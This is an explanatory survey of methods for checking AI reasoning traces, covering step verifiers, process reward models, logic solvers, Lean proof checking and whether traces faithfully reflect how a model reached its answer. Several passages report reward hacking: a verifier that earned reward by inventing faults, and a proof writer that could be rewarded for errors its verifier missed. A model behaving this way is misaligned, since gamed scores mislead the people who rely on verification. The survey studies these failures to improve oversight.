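| The tax is $10 | The tax rate and the $56 | No, it is $5.60 |
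| The total is $66 | The $56 and the $10 | Yes |

The first error is the $24. The subtraction passes because the checker takes the $24 as given. If it didn't, one mistake would make every later step fail, and the checker could not tell where the reasoning went wrong.

Fixing only the first error would give 60 + 10 = $70, making a right answer wrong. First-error labels can mislead in longer arguments too. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvancedMathBench* that proofs written by models often contain a minor slip before the serious mistake. They therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

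### How developers train step verifiers

Process supervision trains a model on feedback about each step, while outcome supervision uses only the final answer. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), Uesato and colleagues compared the two for mathematics in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues established the modern approach in 2023 with PRM800K, a large collection of human labels for individual steps. They found that step labels worked better than outcomes alone. Developers use such labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a trace.

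Human labels are expensive, so later projects such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM generated step labels automatically. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a given step several times and counts how often it reaches the known answer. This measures how promising the step is, which is not quite the same as whether it follows from the earlier steps. The $24 would get a good label if the model often recovered from it or often made the tax error that cancels it.

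Many newer verifiers are judge models that write a critique before giving a verdict. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), the verdict is the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if there is none. Such a verifier can accept a flawed solution, reject a correct one, or identify the wrong step as the first error.

A critique can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that this gave their verifier a loophole during training. Experts had scored proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the experts', so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a fault. The researchers closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the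 faults exist and whether they justify the score. The reward became

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × critique quality

Format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 but names an error that isn't there now gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. So the earlier verifier had reached equally accurate scores with worse reasons. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and its ratings were also part of the reward, so some of the improvement may come from critiques that earned higher ratings without being better.

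Confirming a named fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. They generated many critiques of each proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults each critique named. If enough of the most severe critiques held up, the proof got the score those critiques had given it. If no critique held up, the proof got full marks. This process completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training.

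### The theory of checking every prefix

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical theory of step verification. Its verifier takes the problem and the trace up to some step (a prefix), and decides whether the last step follows validly from what comes before. It checks each prefix in turn, and the first one it rejects marks the first error.

The theory distinguishes false acceptances, where the verifier accepts an incorrect step, from false rejections, where it rejects a correct one. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules for what counts as a valid step, one of which is right, and an expert reveals the correct verdict after each attempt. A verifier that follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. A verifier that must never accept an incorrect step has to reject anything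 that even one remaining rule rejects, and in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes. In the example that Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing a single false acceptance reduces the total to one mistake. Requiring that a learned verifier never accept an incorrect step can therefore make it reject many correct ones.

These results assume that one of the candidate rules is perfect and that a checker can judge each step from the problem and the preceding steps alone. The jacket calculation fits the second assumption. But Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that such checks don't guarantee progress towards an answer, so a trace full of true but irrelevant statements could pass.

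*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many AI agents for mathematical research, lists other ways a proof can fail even though each section looks plausible. The proof may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, change the meaning of a symbol, omit a case or prove something other than the original statement. A prefix check might catch the changed symbol, but an omitted case doesn't appear in any step. The system therefore also has verifiers read the whole proof as one argument. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if most verifiers would accept it.

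### Why small error rates matter in long traces

A verifier that is right about most steps can still be wrong about many traces. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that a completely correct 30-step trace passes is

0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

To pass 95% of such traces, the verifier could reject only about one correct step in 600.

Suppose 10 of 100 traces contain one bad step, and the verifier catches 90% of bad steps. It will reject about 9 of the 10 flawed traces but also about 41 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than one in five of its rejections will be justified.

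Checking each rejected step a second time can help. If the verifier rejects a step only when it fails two independent checks, the false rejection rate falls to 0.04% and about 99% of correct 30-step traces pass. However, the verifier then catches only 81% of bad steps.

False rejections matter less while a model is still writing, because it can try the step again. Balcan and colleagues show that a model that gets each next step right 80% of the time has about a 0.1% chance of completing 30 correct steps. With a perfect verifier and up to five independent attempts at each step, its chance rises to about 99%. A strict verifier is therefore more useful during writing than for judging a finished trace, where a false rejection discards a good argument.

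### Checking steps against source documents

For factual questions, a step is valid only if the evidence supports it. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks this for questions that require information from several passages. For example, a model might have to find out who directed a film, which town the director was born in and which country that town is in.

Each step must be a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (film, directed by, person). The verifier looks for four kinds of error in a fixed order:

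- **Procedural:** the steps go in a loop or don't connect.
- **Attribution:** an entity or relation isn't in the passages.
- **Logical:** the entities are there, but the relation between them is wrong.
- **Final answer:** each step is fine, but the reasoning doesn't reach the correct answer.

If a step fails, the verifier explains why and suggests a correction, and the model tries again before going on. To train the verifier, the researchers had another model insert errors of known types into correct reasoning. They then added examples of mistakes that the first version of the verifier had made.

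SAFE's average accuracy across three sets of questions and five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative using the same models. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. This is good evidence for a separate verifier, although Kwon and colleagues trained theirs specifically for the task. The figures measure the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show how often the verifier judged a step correctly.

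The researchers excluded 3% to 14% of the benchmark questions, depending on the dataset, because their program found no complete path from the passages to the official answer. The verifier checks only whether the passages support a step, so a false step can pass if the passages are wrong.

### How well models locate errors

Verifiers can do well on easy mathematics. *VeryTrace* (2026), which translates traces into a structured form before checking them, detected errors in the grade-school part of ProcessBench with a precision of 0.895 and a recall of 0.903. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps.

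Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four smaller recent models on PRMBench, which contains three broad types of faulty step: those that are merely redundant, those that are logically invalid, and those with problems such as missing conditions. The last three columns show how often each model identified the first error.

| Model | Accuracy over all steps | First error, all types | First error, invalid steps | First error, missing conditions and similar |
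|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81% | 66% | 77% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70% | 61% | 75% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 58% | 71% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 79% | 64% | 71% | 48% |

Accuracy over all steps is the less informative measure, because a verifier that accepted every step would score 90% if one step in ten were wrong. All four models found invalid steps much more reliably than missing conditions, which suggests that they are better at judging the steps in a trace than at noticing omissions.

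Ling and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to each problem, to test whether uncertainty about the answer was hurting their performance. Providing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. Knowing that the jacket costs $66 does not help a checker find the $24, and it might even make the trace look better, since the trace ends at $66.

### Right answers from wrong steps

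*PRO-Step* (2026) measured how often correct answers rest on flawed steps when a model searches for information and reasons about it. When the researchers selected training examples by final answer alone, 19.8% of the selected examples with correct answers had at least one flawed intermediate step. When they also used a step verifier, the share fell to 10.7%. A judge model decided which steps were flawed, using the same criteria as the labels that trained the verifier, so human readers might find a smaller improvement.

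Not every wrong step makes the final argument invalid. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped which earlier statements each step in a reasoning model's trace used as premises. Of the incorrect steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% to a correct one, so about 29% of the incorrect steps that fed into an answer still led to a correct one.

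The first error in a long trace may be in an attempt that the model later dropped, so a checker should work out which steps the conclusion depends on before calling the reasoning invalid.

Averaging step scores is a poor substitute for requiring every step the conclusion depends on to be correct. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scores each step 1, 0.5 or 0 and classifies a trace as flawed if its average is below 0.8. By this rule, an otherwise correct ten-step argument with one completely wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, even if the conclusion depends on that step. An average may still be useful for comparing models.

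### Grading whole proofs

AI systems can now write competition proofs at the highest human level. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2026. Grading such proofs automatically has been harder than one might expect.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. This gave them 48 solutions, which experts and models graded from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

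κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, where w_ij = (i − j)² / 49

O_ij is how often one grader gives i and the other gives j, and E_ij is how often this would happen by chance. Because the difference is squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The two experts' kappa was 0.76. No model in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best model reached 0.53. Some models systematically gave marks that were too high. Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts, Kimi-K2.5 gave about two points too many on average.

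The researchers improved the results by having a model defend every possible grade and then judge how fair each defence was, with more attempts for the promising grades. Average kappa across four models rose to 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the best existing prompt. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't yet grade proofs of new results. The exam also had only six problems, so the exact figures could change considerably on another one.

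Kong and colleagues tested graders on 888 undergraduate-level and doctoral-level proofs without giving the graders a marking scheme. They counted a verdict as fully correct only if the grader's reasons also agreed with the experts'.

| Grader | Accepted valid proofs, with good reasons | Rejected invalid proofs | Rejected invalid proofs, with good reasons | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
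| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two columns that require good reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections were based on wrong or incomplete reasons. An author who used those reasons to repair a proof could waste a lot of time.

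GPT-5.5 was also too strict. When it rejected a valid proof, it was almost always because it treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as serious errors. Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient and accepted most invalid proofs. Newer models have since replaced both, but a single accuracy figure still wouldn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient.

Kong and colleagues then trained a much smaller model as a verifier, using about 2,000 expert annotations. Training on difficult, mostly flawed proofs made it reject too many valid ones. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs raised the share of valid proofs it accepted from 56.8% to 81.4%. The final system accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. On 94 proofs not used in training, it scored 82.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 70.6. These scores cover only the verdicts, not the reasons given for them, so they are not comparable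 with the 65.1 in the table.

### Omitted premises

A checker who requires every premise to be stated will reject most good arguments. In the jacket trace, "adding 10% tax gives $66" leaves out the premise that the tax applies to the reduced price. This omission is routine if the question states that premise, but it is a gap in the reasoning if the question leaves open which price is taxed.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives its model verifiers rules for deciding which gaps in an argument count. A verifier that objects that something is "not shown" must also identify what remains unproved and explain how this undermines the conclusion. A gap counts if filling it would take real work, such as proving a new lemma, handling a missing case or checking that a theorem's conditions hold.

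Another remedy is to write out the missing premises. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof in ordinary language as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. A final stage picks out the serious objections.

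In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier result but contains both signs. The verifier caught the error when the earlier result was written out as a premise beside the lemma.

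The researchers compared this method with a judge that read the original proof. On 16 research-level proofs with expert reports, one run of their method found 66% of the known errors and the ordinary judge found 54%, with about the same precision. On 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed errors, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. When rewriting a proof, a model may also misstate a premise or correct the mistake it was supposed to expose. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing the rewritten proof with the original and correcting discrepancies.

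### Shared blind spots

Asking several verifiers helps less if they all miss the same errors. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports an example from that year's olympiad. Two verifiers, the system's own and one that had no part in the competition run, each estimated its score at about 32 out of 42. The official graders gave it 30. The researchers attribute the difference to errors that model-based verifiers all tend to miss.

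Repeated checks by one model seem to have the same problem. In a single check, Kong and colleagues' trained verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. If its checks had been independent, requiring a proof to pass eight of them would have meant accepting only about 19% of valid proofs and rejecting almost 100% of invalid ones. The actual figures were 79.4% and 85.0%. The verifier evidently makes mostly the same mistakes each time, so the extra checks rejected few additional valid proofs but still let many invalid ones through.

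The problem can be worse when a model checks its own work. Shao and colleagues found that a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. Barkallah and colleagues describe a related failure, which other researchers call a "Cognitive Well", in which a grader misses the same basic mistake in a whole family of proofs. To remedy this, the researchers who use that term extracted individual lemmas and checked them in a fresh context, without the surrounding argument.

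Another precaution is to use a different model as the checker. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), each set of solutions to the 2026 olympiad was audited by a model other than the one that wrote it, and three former medallists reviewed the audits. The human review is important because two verifiers can agree and both be wrong, as the 32-point estimate shows.

### Models trained to satisfy the verifier

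Developers also use verifiers to train the models that write the reasoning. Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof writer for the proof and for an honest assessment of it:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The reward applies when the output has the required format. The assessment score is high when the writer's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the writer's comments are accurate. If the verifier gives a flawed proof 0, a writer that accurately reports the flaw gets a reward of 0.24, while one that rates the proof perfect gets 0. But if the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof 1, the writer can get the full reward by rating it perfect. Training can therefore encourage errors that the verifier overlooks.

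Balcan and colleagues explain that a verifier that performs well on a fixed test set may not be enough, because its verdicts change what the writer produces next and soon lead to reasoning unlike the verifier's training examples. They prove that a verifier trained only on recorded exchanges between the writer and an expert can accept far more incorrect steps than one corrected on the traces that result from its own verdicts.

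As the writer improved, Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier on the writer's difficult new proofs. For hard contest problems, they also had the system revise its proofs until one passed all 64 verification attempts or the system reached its limit on rounds. Human experts graded the best proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90. The proofs for the problems that the experts marked as fully solved had passed all 64 checks, so on these contests the writer had not simply learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

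## Checking steps with calculation, logic solvers and proof assistants

Programs that apply fixed rules can check reasoning without the blind spots that language models share. The simplest kind recomputes the arithmetic in a step. A logic solver is stronger and can determine whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A proof assistant such as Lean is stronger still and checks a complete proof down to the basic rules of logic. But these programs can't process ordinary language, so the reasoning must first be translated into a formal language, usually by a language model.

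Recomputing catches "25% of $80 is $24", because the program gets $20. It would not catch the trace that subtracts one percentage from the other, because 25 − 10 is 15 and 15% off $80 is $68. To detect that the operation is wrong, a program needs the rules of the problem as well as the numbers.

### How a solver tests a conclusion

A conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true. With P for the premises and Q for the conclusion:

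P entails Q if and only if P ∧ ¬Q is unsatisfiable

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and a formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment of values makes it true. The solver therefore assumes the conclusion is false and searches for a case that fits the premises, a method logicians call refutation.

For example, Alice, Bob and Carol each have a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. Bob has the cat, and Alice does not have the dog. To test whether Alice has the fish, suppose that she doesn't. She must then have the cat or the dog, but Bob has the cat, and the clue about Alice rules out the dog. No arrangement is left, so Alice must have the fish.

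Let r be the jacket's reduced price and t the total. The premises are r = 80 − 0.25 × 80 and t = r + 0.10 × r. To test the answer $66, the solver adds the constraint t ≠ 66. The premises give r = 60 and t = 66, so the constraints have no solution and $66 follows from the premises. To test $68, the solver adds t ≠ 68 instead. The values r = 60 and t = 66 satisfy all three constraints, so $68 does not follow, and the solver can output these values as a counterexample.

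A second query, with the claim itself in place of its negation, separates four situations:

| Premises and negated claim | Premises and claim | Verdict | Jacket example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | The claim follows | The total is $66 |
| Possible | Impossible | The claim contradicts the premises | The total is $68 |
| Possible | Possible | The claim is consistent but does not follow | The total is $66, but the question leaves open which price the tax applies to |
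| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict one another | Any total, if the premises give the reduced price as both $60 and $56 |

A solver may also fail to reach a verdict on a difficult formula, which is not evidence against the step.

### Executing the calculations and auditing the rest

Most traces mix calculations with steps that are hard to express as formulas. *VeryTrace* divides the work between a program and a model:

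1. A model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the trace, because a translator that had read the trace might leave out a constraint that the trace violates.
2. A model rewrites the trace as small steps, each with a type (calculation, assumption, deduction or conclusion) and a list of the earlier statements it uses.
3. A program checks that no step relies on a later one, executes the calculations and tests any constraint written as a formula.
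4. A judge model audits the deductions, the assumptions, the remaining constraints and the conclusion.
5. If anything fails, the original model gets a report that identifies the faulty step, and it revises the trace. The process allows up to five rounds.

The researchers tested the system on 30 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 300 tasks in which a robot must cross a grid, and questions about family relations in short stories. They compared it with ordinary chain of thought and with chain-of-verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

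| Model and method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, chain of thought | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| The same, chain-of-verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| The same, VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, chain of thought | 3.3 | 8.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, chain-of-verification | 3.3 | 13.7 | 44.0 |
| The same, VeryTrace | 26.7 | 36.3 | 61.7 |

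Qwen's gain on AIME is two problems. Llama's gains are larger, but the stronger Qwen model translated and audited Llama's traces, so Qwen's feedback may account for part of those gains.

The program executed 80.7% of the calculation steps on AIME but only 2.8% on family relations, where the judge model handled the rest. In another experiment, a model took over all the program's calculation and constraint checks. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME and from an average of 90.3% to 86.7% on planning. The planning result was still far above the 60.3% for ordinary chain of thought, so most of the improvement there seems to come from the structured steps and repeated repairs. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, VeryTrace caught most of the errors but also rejected 11.4% of the correct solutions.

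### Checking each step before the model writes the next

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, give the solver a larger role. The model writes one step at a time, in three parts: the premises it uses, any background knowledge, and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into formulas, and the solver Z3 tests by refutation whether the conclusion follows. The step then gets a score:

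score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable and all of them can be true together, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the premises contradict it or the translation never produces a usable formula, and between 0 and 1 if the solver can't decide. λ sets the balance between fidelity and verification.

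If the step scores at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5, the model continues. Otherwise it receives a description of the failure and tries again. After two failed attempts, the system keeps the highest-scoring candidate and moves on, so a finished trace can contain steps that never passed. Readers need the log of each step's result to identify those steps.

The researchers tested seven older or smaller models on eight sets of questions, including logic puzzles, science and tax law. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, and the share of questions it answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share rose from 9.2% to 32.8%, but its accuracy rose only from 55.1% to 56.8%.

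The gains in verified steps may overstate any improvement in reasoning because the same translator and solver guided the writing and scored the result. A model may have learned from the feedback to phrase its steps in a way that GPT-4o-mini could translate, without reasoning any better. The results also varied between models. On the tax questions, the share of unverified steps fell from 32.6% to 10.8% for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 55.0% to 68.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

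### Consistency is weaker than entailment

It takes less work to test whether a new claim contradicts what the model has already claimed. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to grid puzzles like the one about the pets. The model makes one assertion per turn, such as "Alice, pet, cat", and a program keeps a table of the options still open for each person. If an assertion fits the table, the program accepts it and crosses off the options it rules out. Otherwise, the program reports the contradiction and the model tries again.

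The researchers state that this guarantees consistency, not entailment. The table starts with every option open, and the program checks each assertion only against those it has already accepted, not against the clues. If the model's first assertion is "Alice has the cat", the program accepts it, even if the clues imply that Bob has the cat. The program then rejects the model's later, correct assertion that Bob has the cat. An entailment test that used the clues as premises would have rejected the first assertion.

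With Claude Haiku, SymStep solved 12 of 14 puzzles written by the researchers and 28 of 35 from a published benchmark. A second version, which also gives hints about which option to settle next, solved all 14 of the researchers' puzzles and 34 of the 35 benchmark puzzles. But on six scheduling puzzles, the hints reduced the number solved from five to four. On 35 algebra problems, SymStep without hints solved 66%, while ordinary chain of thought solved 89%.

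The hints seem to have mattered more than the checking. Over three runs of six puzzles, hints alone led to a correct solution every time, while checking alone did so 72% of the time. The failures with checking alone came from models that stopped making progress, not from contradictions. In the paper's sample transcript, two of the hints list only one remaining option, which gives away the answer.

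The comparison with ordinary prompting is also doubtful. Chain of thought scored 0 on all 35 benchmark puzzles, even those with only two houses. The researchers acknowledge that their program misread longer answers from another model, Claude Sonnet, and a similar fault could explain these zeros.

### When the formal statement means something else

A solver or proof assistant checks the formal statement, not the sentence in the trace, so it can miss a translation error. Suppose the trace adds 10% tax to a price r of $60, but the translator writes this as t = r + 0.10 × 80. The solver will confirm that the total is $68, because that follows from the equation, even though the equation taxes $80 instead of $60.

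*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, is a compact set.) Here are two formal readings, where K is the set and f the function:

- **Faithful:** there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- **Reversed:** for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

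The faithful version requires a single x that works for every y, but the reversed version lets x depend on y, so choosing x = y always works. A proof assistant would accept a one-line proof of the reversed statement, and a reader who saw only "verified" might think it had confirmed the real theorem.

A literal translation can also be wrong. The theorem fails if K is empty, but the usual wording doesn't mention this, so a faithful formal version has to add the condition that K is not empty.

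Contradictory premises are more dangerous because they make every conclusion pass. Suppose a trace gives the reduced price as $60 in one place and $56 in another, and the translator includes both as premises. No values satisfy both premises, so none satisfy them together with the negation of any claim. The solver will therefore accept any price for the jacket, including $66 and $1,000.

### How often translations are wrong

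In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations into Lean change the meaning. They gave eight systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed. The researchers counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two judge models gave it at least 9 out of 10.

The best system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed both tests. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and the majority confirmed errors in 54. At least 23.8% of the statements therefore had a translation that compiled in Lean but differed in meaning from the original.

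Access to Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce more faithful translations, but it also raised the share of compiling translations that the judges found unfaithful from 17% to 37%. When the model worked in one attempt without tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges found 9 of them unfaithful, which left 45 faithful ones. With Lean's feedback, 203 compiled and 76 were judged unfaithful, which left 127. A model that revises its code until Lean accepts it may change the meaning along the way.

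Newer models do much better. In one attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. A judge rejected 54 of these translations in total, but two models reviewed those 54 and found real errors in only 4. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the full error rate is unknown. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

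A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. If e is the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects, then

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

With m and f both at 10%, this share is 79% when 30% of translations are wrong but only 8% when 1% are.

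Translation error rates for textbook statements may be a poor guide to reasoning traces, because textbook statements are nearly all true. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%), which are the ones a checker most needs to catch. In 12 cases, a student's small mistake had prevented the translation from compiling, and the system corrected it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Similarly, the jacket trace with the $24 discount would pass if the translator replaced the 24 with 20.

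### Safeguards

One safeguard is back-translation, in which a model turns the formal version back into ordinary language for comparison with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this can hide errors, because a wrong formal statement may be translated into text that seems to match the original. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, therefore translate a rule into formulas, the formulas back into English, and that English into formulas again. Z3 then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent by searching for a case in which they differ.

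The test covered 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, the two versions were equivalent for 45–67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When a model diagnosed the faulty translation and redid it, the range rose to 79–86%.

One of the researchers judged 25 translations without seeing Z3's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. A failure is therefore weak evidence against the first translation, since the error may have come later. A pass can also be misleading. If the first translation leaves out the tax, the English version will describe a jacket without tax, and the second formal version will match the first.

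Several independent translations can expose an ambiguity. If some apply the tax to the reduced price and others to the original price, the question needs clarifying. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different models may make the same mistake. Comparing translations automatically can also be difficult in advanced mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove 183 pairs of accepted Lean translations equivalent and succeeded with 113, leaving the other 70 undecided.

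A third safeguard is to have the solver check whether the premises contradict each other before testing any conclusion. LogicTrack does this as part of its fidelity score. The test would catch the two reduced prices, but it would not detect a missing premise or just one wrong premise, such as an original price of $90.

### What a Lean proof of a Navier–Stokes theorem establishes

Unlike a solver, a proof assistant needs someone to supply the whole proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. One of Hales's examples is a 2026 result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a solution can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit, when an outside force acts on the fluid.

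Lean's acceptance of the proof shows that the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code, so nobody has to check the individual inferences by hand. But Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, stress that a Lean certificate doesn't guarantee that the statement means what its readers think. For the Navier–Stokes theorem, people still had to read the formal definitions of the equations, the force and the blowup, and compare them with the intended problem. They also had to check that the code added no extra axioms and didn't use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof.

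A reviewer also needs to check whether the formal proof follows the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that it doesn't in this case. This doesn't count against the theorem, because a different valid proof establishes it equally well. But it means that Lean's acceptance of the formal proof doesn't show that the written argument is valid, which is what someone checking a reasoning trace needs to know. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, though a correct translation of a particular text is still possible.

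OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error. AI-written Lean code needs further tests before readers rely on it, and nobody had yet run them systematically on these papers. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can cause it to accept a false theorem. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts Lean-verified results but says that doing so is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proofs himself.

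### Why a formal proof does not show how the model found the result

Lean checks the finished proof, regardless of how it was produced. The model might have remembered a published argument, tried thousands of approaches and kept the one that worked, or worked backwards from a known answer. A separate model may have written the formal version afterwards.

The jacket example shows the same limit. If the model copies $66 from the colleague's note and then writes correct steps, a program will confirm the arithmetic, a solver will confirm that the answer follows, and Lean will accept a proof that 80 × 0.75 × 1.10 = 66. All three results will be correct, but they would be the same if the model had calculated the answer itself.

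## Combining the tests and reporting what they cover

A proof assistant can confirm that an argument is valid without showing whether the model used it to reach its answer, and an edit test can show that an answer depends on the stated steps even when those steps are wrong. Anyone judging a model's reasoning therefore needs several tests, and should decide beforehand how each result will count.

### A testing sequence

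Suppose a retailer wants a model to answer price questions like the one about the jacket, and staff will read its traces. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. **State the claim.** "The reasoning is trustworthy" is too vague to test. "When a colleague's note changes the answer, the trace mentions the note" is specific enough.
2. **Choose tests that the access allows.** Stored text allows validity checks and a judge's opinion on faithfulness. Hint tests also require sending prompts, most edit tests require control of the trace, and internal methods require the network itself.
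3. **Check faithfulness and validity separately.** Both checks should use the same traces, but whoever judges the steps shouldn't know how the faithfulness tests came out.
4. **Examine the disagreements.** The tester reads the traces on which the tests conflict before calculating any rates.
5. **State the scope.** The verdict names the model, tasks and influences that the tests covered.

Li and colleagues propose reporting the claim and its scope in a short "licensing statement". It gives the property claimed and the material examined, then labels each link in the chain as supported, unsupported or assumed. The links run from model to trace, from trace to answer, and from both to a monitor. A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some of those links are only assumed, and not licensed if any of them is unsupported.

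In their example, a university wants to know whether a tutoring model, DeepSeek-14B, gives in to false claims of authority. A monitor model correctly classified all 22 test cases, so the university can use it to flag similar answers. The reasoning traces mentioned the authority in 73% of cases, but seven experiments on the network's internals failed to isolate how it affected the answer. The university therefore should not present the trace to students as an account of how the model reached its answer. Nobody tested whether the answer depended on the written steps, so this dependence remains an assumption.

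### Which results support which conclusion

| Does the trace mention the tested influence? | Does editing the steps change the answer? | Are the steps valid? | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The trace is a usable argument and a partly confirmed account of how the model reached the answer |
| No | Yes | Yes | The steps helped produce the answer, but the trace leaves out something that mattered |
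| No | No | Yes | The argument can support the answer, but there is no evidence that the model used it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The trace helps to diagnose the model's mistake, but does not support the answer |
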